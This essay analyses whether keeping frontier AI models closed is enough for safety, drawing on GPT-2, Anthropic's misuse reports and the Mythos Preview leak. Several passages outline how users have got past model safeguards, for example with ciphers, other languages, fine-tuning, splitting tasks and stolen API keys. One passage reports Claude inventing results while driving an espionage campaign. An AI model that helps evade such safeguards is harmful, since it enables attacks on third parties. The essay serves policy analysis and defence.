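# Is Keeping Frontier AI Models Closed a Sufficient Safety Measure?

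## What keeping a model closed means, and the arguments for and against it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means customers can use them over the internet but never receive a copy. The companies give safety as a main reason. A model that helps a virologist or a security engineer can also help a terrorist or a thief, and a company that holds the only copy can refuse to serve people who would misuse it. Other developers, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, have published models that anyone can download, and OpenAI has also published a few.

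People who argue about closed models often confuse whether closing a model makes it harder to misuse with whether closing it is enough to make it safe. A model can be dangerous even if it is hard for criminals to access.

### Weights and levels of access

A frontier AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, examine it and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models, so "open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source".

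There are many options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. The table below condenses these to three and adds a fourth, release to chosen partners.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
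|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Control every use | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Set conditions by contract and, if it runs the model itself, end access | The full GPT-2 from May 2019 |
| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms | Filter requests, monitor use, ban accounts, change or withdraw the model | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
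| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Publish a newer version and ask websites to take copies down | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

"Closed" covers the top three rows, which have little in common except where the weights are kept. A chatbot that anybody can open in a browser is a closed model, and so is a system that only a few dozen engineers have ever used. Some providers of public services also let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples. This gives outsiders some power over the model's behaviour even though they never receive the weights.

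### GPT-2 and GPT-4

The public argument over withholding language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for several coherent paragraphs, though even on familiar topics only about half its attempts came out well. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake social media posts. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code.

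OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and in the meantime partner researchers outside OpenAI studied the unreleased sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases gave time to weigh risks and benefits before the next size came out.

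By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size copy. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Brown University master's students Gokaslan and Cohen, with colleagues, did release weights for a model of the same size in *OpenGPT-2*, and put the cost of the cloud computing at about $50,000. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to rebuild, and that two people with no earlier experience of language modelling had rebuilt it. They had to assemble their own training data because OpenAI had not published any. Four years on, people were still downloading that dataset close to 500,000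 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Misuse was clearly possible, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

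OpenAI was reasoning here about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Even if each release adds only a little risk, the total still climbs over many releases.

It is hard to say whether the nine months of caution prevented anything. No misuse was observed, but that could equally mean that withholding GPT-2 worked or that the model was too weak to be useful to criminals. OpenAI said that it could not be aware of all threats. According to CSET, many machine learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for media attention, and many complained that they could not check the work, while people in AI policy mostly approved. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them where none existed. GPT-2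 was useful as a rehearsal, but it is weak evidence that keeping models closed protects the public.

Its lesson about replication also needs updating. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so students will not rebuild one over a summer. But a well-funded rival could build and publish an equivalent, someone could copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs (distillation), or the weights could leak. In 2022, Stability AI initially offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

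When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could use the model by paying for a subscription. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data or the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew capable enough to be very harmful.

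In 2019 OpenAI published its method but withheld the model. With GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model while keeping the method secret. This secrecy does almost nothing to stop a criminal customer, who doesn't need to know what was in the training data. It does slow down anyone trying to build a rival model, which could include a hostile government, but it also prevents independent researchers from finding out how the model came to behave as it does. OpenAI said that it was committed to independent auditing and would share further details with outside parties who could advise on this trade-off. Since GPT-4, companies' commercial interests and stated safety reasons have tended to favor the same policy, so the policy alone is poor evidence of a company's motive.

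### The safety argument

The case for keeping models closed does not depend on anyone's motives, and it is stronger than the history of GPT-2 suggests. It has four premises.

1. Some capabilities of frontier models could enable a few people to cause mass harm.
2. Safeguards against harmful use last only while the developer controls access to the model.
3. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
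4. A provider that keeps the weights can watch how people use the model, exclude those who abuse it, and withdraw the model altogether.

If all four hold, a developer whose model has such capabilities should not publish the weights.

The usual example for the premise about mass harm comes from biology. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models may be able to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against such viruses takes years even in the best case. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions, so he was not reporting an established result, and his company sells closed access. Some support comes from a wider group. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could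 not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is weak evidence, but it may be enough to act on when the possible harm is so large.

To safeguard a model, a developer trains it to refuse certain requests and usually adds classifiers, separate programs that scan its inputs and outputs. Users of a closed service can't undo the training or turn off the classifiers. A user with the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and can run it without the classifiers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay of February 2026, makes this case at length, and it is somewhat more persuasive because its author otherwise favours open models and opposes regulating them at present. Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to remove its safeguards, so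 the worry is about the few who have both. Some developers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but their results remain disputed.

Hardly anyone disputes that an open release is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but the copies already downloaded remain on other people's machines. The publisher also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version, so a flaw discovered after release stays in circulation for good.

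A provider's powers are just as real. After launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic at one point suspended all access to it and to its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, which no publisher of downloadable weights could have done. But having these powers doesn't show how much abuse a provider notices, or how soon. That has to be established for each company.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that its defenders often leave unstated. The first is that the weights stay with the developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get a frontier model with none of the developer's restraints. The second assumption is that nobody else is giving away an equally dangerous model.

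The conclusion covers only models that satisfy the premise about mass harm. Amodei accepts this limit. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies like his from competition, but denied that this had ever been his aim. He instead proposed safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, which implies that he does not consider closure sufficient.

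### An early challenge, and three objections

Academic critics had disputed the assumptions behind keeping models closed well before the models of 2026 existed. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) conceded that several studies had found fewer safety problems in closed models, and that nobody can roll back an open one. But they denied that closed models are reliably safe. Users had bypassed the safeguards by writing in cipher, switching to another language, telling the model to repeat a word, and using the developer's own fine-tuning service. Eiras and colleagues argued that a developer cannot always cut off access, because weights leak (an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models) and some customers run closed models on their own premises. They doubted that regulating the big companies would do much to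 stop criminals, who ignore regulation and can build their own models. They also thought it a mistake to expect the provider to solve every safety problem, when police, internet companies and controls on dangerous materials already help prevent people from using information in an attack.

Part of this is now out of date. Eiras and colleagues saw no evidence that AI could discover zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, and they thought AI did little to raise the risk of biological attack. Less than two years later, Bengio and colleagues described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, as well as the worrying biology tests. The premise about mass harm is much better supported than it was in 2024. But the points about leaks and evasion still hold. Bengio and colleagues also found that people who try to get past the safeguards of current models still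 succeed at a high rate.

Critics have since settled on three objections, and those who hold one often argue as if they had established all three.

One argument against closure is that it does not keep capabilities away from malicious people for long. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so a criminal who can wait that long does not need a closed model. Supporters of closure can reply that a delay is still useful, which is all OpenAI claimed for GPT-2. How useful it is depends on how long the defence takes. A software company that learns of a flaw may be able to repair it within weeks, so several months' warning could make a great difference. For pandemic viruses, Amodei estimates that the defence would take years. If he is right, a delay of under a year helps least against the threat that makes the most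 frightening case for closure, though it would still mean fewer months of exposure.

A more ambitious answer is that closed models will be so far ahead when it matters that whoever controls them can deal with any threat from open ones. The essay of February 2026 quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who took roughly this view but said he was not confident of it. He expected that very powerful AI with access to government intelligence would probably discover a terrorist group building a weapon with an open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that such a defence amounts to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could impose alone and few leaders in AI are willing to advocate. That objection seems right, but it counts as much against open release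 as against relying on keeping models closed.

Another objection is that closure, even if it kept out every malicious person, would address only misuse by outsiders. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control over an AI system) and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Keeping criminals out addresses malicious use, but it does not make a model's advice to ordinary customers sounder. It also does not stop a model that pursues aims its developer never intended, because that model is already inside the developer's own computers.

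This point can be overstated, though. A provider that finds a fault in its closed model can correct it for every user at once, which a developer that has published its weights cannot do. The February 2026 essay also argues that loss of control is a worse problem with open models, because many people will run them and many of those people will take few precautions. Keeping a model closed gives a careful developer at least one place to apply precautions, but it doesn't ensure that the developer is careful.

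The remaining objection is that closure gives the developer control over the technology with no outside check. Eiras and colleagues observed that even if AI systems did exactly what their makers wanted, the makers might want things that are bad for their users or for everyone. This worry would grow if developers fully succeeded in making AI do what they want. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* also treats open models as one of the few checks on frontier companies, which is much of why its author is so reluctant to give them up. Open weights are an incomplete remedy, however, because, as Eiras and colleagues admit, for-profit companies also make most of the large open models and decide what goes into them.

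It is useful to separate these objections because they call for different responses. If capabilities spread quickly, closure fails to contain them, and the remedy, if there is one, is better defences or slowing the spread. If closure covers only some of the risks, it may work perfectly and still need other measures alongside it. If closure concentrates power in the developer, the problem gets worse the better closure works, and the remedy is some form of outside oversight. The objections about speed and power also conflict. A developer can't keep a capability to itself for long if rivals give away an equivalent model within months, so critics can raise both objections but can hardly press both at full strength about the same model at the same time.

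### Is safety a property of the model?

These arguments all assume that one can tell how dangerous a model is by examining the model alone. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption, at least for misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that safety depends on the setting in which someone uses a model, and that the model usually has no information about that setting.

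Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. A phishing email may say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer who wanted to be certain that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it writing emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information did 50 times more than false information to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media. They also argue that the hard parts of a biological attack are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading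 the result, and that most questions a would-be attacker would ask along the way are ordinary biology questions.

They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Their conclusion excludes a few kinds of output that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

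They suggest that, if they are right, the difference between open and closed release may not matter much. But they want the two compared separately for each kind of misuse. Using a framework they developed with others, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws applied to an earlier generation of models.

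Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that closed providers have one real advantage, the ability to monitor their users. It is difficult to tell from a single request whether someone means harm, but much easier from an account's history of hundreds of requests, especially once an attack has happened and investigators know what to look for. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor could not say how well this monitoring worked, since developers disclosed so little about it.

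The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that safety is *sometimes* a property of the model, and that where it makes sense to intervene depends on the harm. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous is safer in every setting. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. Refusals can also make sense for a category of request that is dangerous and that few honest people need to make. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this. They think a blanket refusal to generate nude images is a worthwhile trade, and say that developers can try to enforce it in the model, "at least for closed models".

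Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is also limited because it concerns a model that answers one request at a time. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, may write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords. By then it has most of the context that they say it lacks. An attacker can respond by splitting the work into pieces that each look innocent, so their argument still applies to agents, but less strongly than to chatbots.

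Keeping a model closed helps most when refusals or filters can catch a harmful request, because closure stops users from removing those safeguards. It helps less when the harmful request looks like an ordinary one. In that case, the provider has to rely on monitoring accounts over time.

### Four questions

Whether keeping a model closed was worthwhile, and what it failed to do, depends on the case. Four questions help distinguish the cases, with GPT-2 as an example.

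1. *What harm was in view?* OpenAI had deceptive and abusive text in mind, produced in bulk. A measure against propaganda should not get credit, or blame, for its effect on something else.
2. *Did access control reduce that harm?* The comparison has to be with what malicious people could have done anyway. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse while it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, so there was no measured harm for the delay to reduce.
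3. *Who bore the cost?* Mostly researchers, who could not check OpenAI's results against the full model, and who in some cases spent their time and computing on building it again.
4. *What harm did it leave untouched?* OpenAI also examined GPT-2 for biases of gender, race and religion. Keeping the weights in San Francisco did nothing to remove them.

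## Spies and criminals using Claude: what a closed provider can see and stop

There was almost no misuse of GPT-2 to study, but there is much more evidence about Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models. Since 2025 the company has described in detail how spies, extortionists and propagandists used Claude through its ordinary services. They used their own or other people's accounts, without access to the weights, until Anthropic noticed them. These cases test the claim that a provider can watch how people use a model and exclude those who abuse it.

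### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

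The group had built software that ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at once. A person chose the target. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the target's network, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

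That figure makes the operation sound more automatic than it was. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had to build the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

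Anthropic's systems detected the attack only after it had gone on for some time. Over the next ten days, investigators traced its extent, banned accounts as they found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. The bans may not have ended the spying, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had already handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who would not necessarily need Claude to keep using it.

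Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. The report listed no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that help victims recognise an attack already seen elsewhere. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without these traces, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them too. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

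### A Russian-linked group in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. This time the company published indicators for several campaigns. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's thinner reports.

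The most serious espionage case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic found its methods and targets consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

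The group did a great deal of damage before Anthropic stopped it:

- It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.
- It took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.
- It took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.
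- It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.
- It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and used their networks to reach the phones and laptops of guests.

AI also helped the group keep its tools working. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and to rebuild it when they were. Anthropic concluded that this shifts costs back onto the defenders, "at least in theory".

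The hotel attacks are the best-corroborated part of the account. Microsoft (2026), which sells security software, published its own investigation on 31 July. It found compromised networks in several countries and attributed the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft said the branch had run AI-supported operations since February and interfered with hotel networks since early May, and that the intrusions were continuing. It thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. The spies therefore had AI assistance for about half a year, though some of it may have come from models other than Claude.

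### ShinyHunters and the stolen keys

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company into paying. They reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. They also told an energy company that they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, a claim Anthropic reported but did not confirm.

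Some of the affiliates stole from software companies to reach their customers. One broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its clients. It then collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An AI provider that takes a day to notice such an attack can still stop the next one, but it will be too late to prevent the first theft of data.

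The affiliates also stole API keys, which are passwords that let a company's software use an AI model and bill the company for it. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

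Stolen keys weaken access control based on accounts. A provider that bans an account assumes that it belongs to the person misusing it. With a stolen key, the attacker's requests appear under the name of a real customer, who pays for them. If the provider shuts the account, it cuts off the victim of the theft. Otherwise, it has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's. Vetting customers doesn't solve this, because a thief can take a key from a company that has passed every check.

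Anthropic stressed that the thieves took these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. It also described a Russian-speaking criminal who stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. Keeping the models closed therefore stopped criminals from getting the weights or the unreleased model, but anyone who could steal a customer's key could still use the models already on sale.

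### What a provider can do about it

A request to a closed model runs on computers that the provider or a business partner controls, so one of them can store it with details of the account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such record. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an account's history can reveal what a single request does not. For example, a Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price enquiries, supplier lists and tender documents, all of which an honest buyer might want. Together, the requests showed an effort to obtain goods in violation of European trade controls.

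The provider's record has gaps because some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests. One platform accessed Claude through such an arrangement and served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell its services.

The provider must next notice the misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers to flag suspicious requests, and investigators then examine the accounts behind them. This sometimes catches misuse early. A French advertising agency had used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic removed the agency before the sites had attracted much of an audience. But Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. A tip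 from OpenAI led it to another operation, in Kenya. Without those tips, both operations might have lasted longer.

Once investigators have linked accounts to an attacker, the provider can ban those accounts. A ban takes effect at once, but the attacker can return if the provider doesn't recognise them. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of the life-science platform, where one user was seeking a grant for experiments to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operators were back within days. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news had gone through 29 accounts. The problem is larger with distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who had switched to a second pool of fraudulent accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

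A provider that bans a user also can't take back what the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering the country's three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the system kept running on a local AI model and the service's own computers.

After a ban, the provider can repair its safeguards for every customer at once, which a publisher of open weights cannot do. Anthropic reported that it had used its findings to improve detection and had launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Its earlier safeguards had failed in one of the cases involving Chinese security agencies, where Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

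Finally, a provider can warn people. Its records may show whom an attacker has been targeting, sometimes before the victims know. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, passed information to governments and told other AI companies about attackers who were also using those companies' models. Warning people is probably the provider's most valuable response to an attacker who is certain to come back, because a warned victim can change its passwords whether or not the attacker still has an account.

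Open-weight models can get similar oversight, since many people use them through a hosting company, which can also keep records and ban customers. But the publisher of the weights cannot make anybody use a host, so a cautious criminal can rent or buy hardware and run the model unmonitored.

Monitoring also has drawbacks, and most of them fall on honest customers. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that safe access to advanced biology requires verified users and some retention of their data. A company with good reasons to want none of its data stored would have to accept some retention, and a legitimate virologist would have to prove who they are.

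### The strongest models

Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities through distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which it judged to have weaker safeguards.

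This is encouraging but limited evidence that Anthropic's stricter safeguards work. Fable only became available in June 2026, so attackers had less than three of the report's nine months to misuse it, and only approved organisations could use the Mythos models. Anthropic would therefore have found fewer cases even if the safeguards had been no better than before. The finding also depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse.

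A biological case gives somewhat better evidence. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help prevent or start a pandemic. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest on offer. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mostly clerical help, so the safeguards apparently reduced the help a determined person could get. The safeguards did much less in two other cases, in which researchers used Claude to redesign toxins that could become medicines or weapons. The classifiers mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

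In hacking, however, the attackers did not need the strongest models. The Russian-linked group and the ShinyHunters affiliates did everything described above with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sold to the public. A company that withholds its best model may still sell one capable enough to be used for extortion.

### Does being watched deter attackers?

Besides helping after somebody has misused a model, monitoring might also discourage people from trying. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this deterrent has been one of the main protections against AI-assisted hacking. An attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record of methods, goals and targets on someone else's computers. If the provider later discovers the attack, defenders learn all of it. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon", after the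 prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is looking, and thinks it has limited attackers' use of AI agents.

Saxe wrote this after the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that many users rated about as good as leading closed models at the kinds of programming that hackers need. Attackers can run it privately, so he thinks they no longer face that drawback. He wants companies to get their best models to defenders quickly rather than close them more tightly. He accepts that some attackers may get access too, since the provider would at least be watching them.

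Some of the people with the most to lose from exposure used Claude anyway. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that they may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and they expected to get away with it for long enough. GTG-20006 also used Claude, months after Anthropic had publicly exposed the Chinese group.

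These cases suggest that monitoring is a weak deterrent against state spies. They don't refute Saxe, because anyone whom monitoring deterred would not appear in Anthropic's records. Monitoring is probably a stronger deterrent against people the police can reach, provided that the provider can identify them. Stolen keys make identification harder, but they only partly remove the deterrent Saxe describes, because they can hide a user's name while the provider still has a record of the methods and targets.

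### What company reports leave out

Anthropic wrote in September that it had disrupted the activity in every case. This does not show how often it succeeds in stopping misuse, because a report on the attackers a company has caught cannot include the ones it missed, so the share disrupted will always be close to 100 per cent. Anthropic described its cases as the most notable and novel it had identified rather than typical misuse, and Martin noted that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it was detecting.

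Anthropic's one partial count comes from a search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The figure is useful but covers only one field and a particular set of users. A real rate of misuse would require an estimate of what the monitoring misses, for instance from a test in which outsiders secretly imitate attackers and count how often the company notices.

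It is also unclear what the attackers would have done without Claude. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the 2025 campaign but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done with ordinary hacking tools. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is an informed guess by an Anthropic employee. In September Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but that the labour they required had changed. Claude therefore probably let the same people attack more victims, more quickly. The evidence doesn't show how many of those victims would have escaped if Claude had not existed, or if the attackers had moved to an open-weight model.

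Anthropic sells closed access, and stories about catching dangerous attackers make its models look powerful and its supervision look necessary. But it also reported operators who came back within days, a surveillance system it couldn't switch off, and safeguards that failed. Those admissions are more believable because they don't help it sell anything.

Anthropic's record also can't be generalized to other closed developers, and an attacker blocked by one company can try another. The nonprofit FAR.AI compared four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It put the cost of finding a reliable way past the safeguards at under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no reliable way past those of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

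The public knows about most of these cases only because Anthropic chose to publish them. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, worried that Anthropic would suffer for its candour because of headlines about criminals using Claude. In remarks quoted by Martin, he said that if nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop".

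## Claude Mythos in 2026: access granted, leaked and withdrawn

The spies and extortionists in Anthropic's misuse reports used models that anyone could buy. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it more tightly, letting only organisations it chose use it. Within three months, outsiders had gained access to the model without permission, Anthropic had put a filtered version of its successor on public sale, and a government order had led the company to switch that successor off for everyone.

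### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked it above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a system. In a few weeks it had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

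Anthropic feared that a model like this would make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, perhaps without taking care over who used them. To give defenders a head start, it set up a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work to secure open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

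OpenAI had made a similar case for releasing GPT-2 in stages, but it mostly wanted time for people to discuss the consequences. Anthropic wanted time for a specific task, finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, so we can measure how much of it was done.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified, although he granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) pointed to a test in which Anthropic had its models turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison also looked up a recent OpenBSD repair that matched Anthropic's description and found that the surrounding code was indeed about 27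 years old. He also quoted open-source maintainers who had noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports. One of them, Daniel Stenberg, who runs the curl project, was spending hours a day on these reports. The maintainers were describing AI tools in general rather than Mythos, but they had no stake in promoting Anthropic's product.

### The leak, and an agency without access

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private group on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The members had not used the model for cyberattacks. They were building simple websites, according to Tech Brew's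 *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

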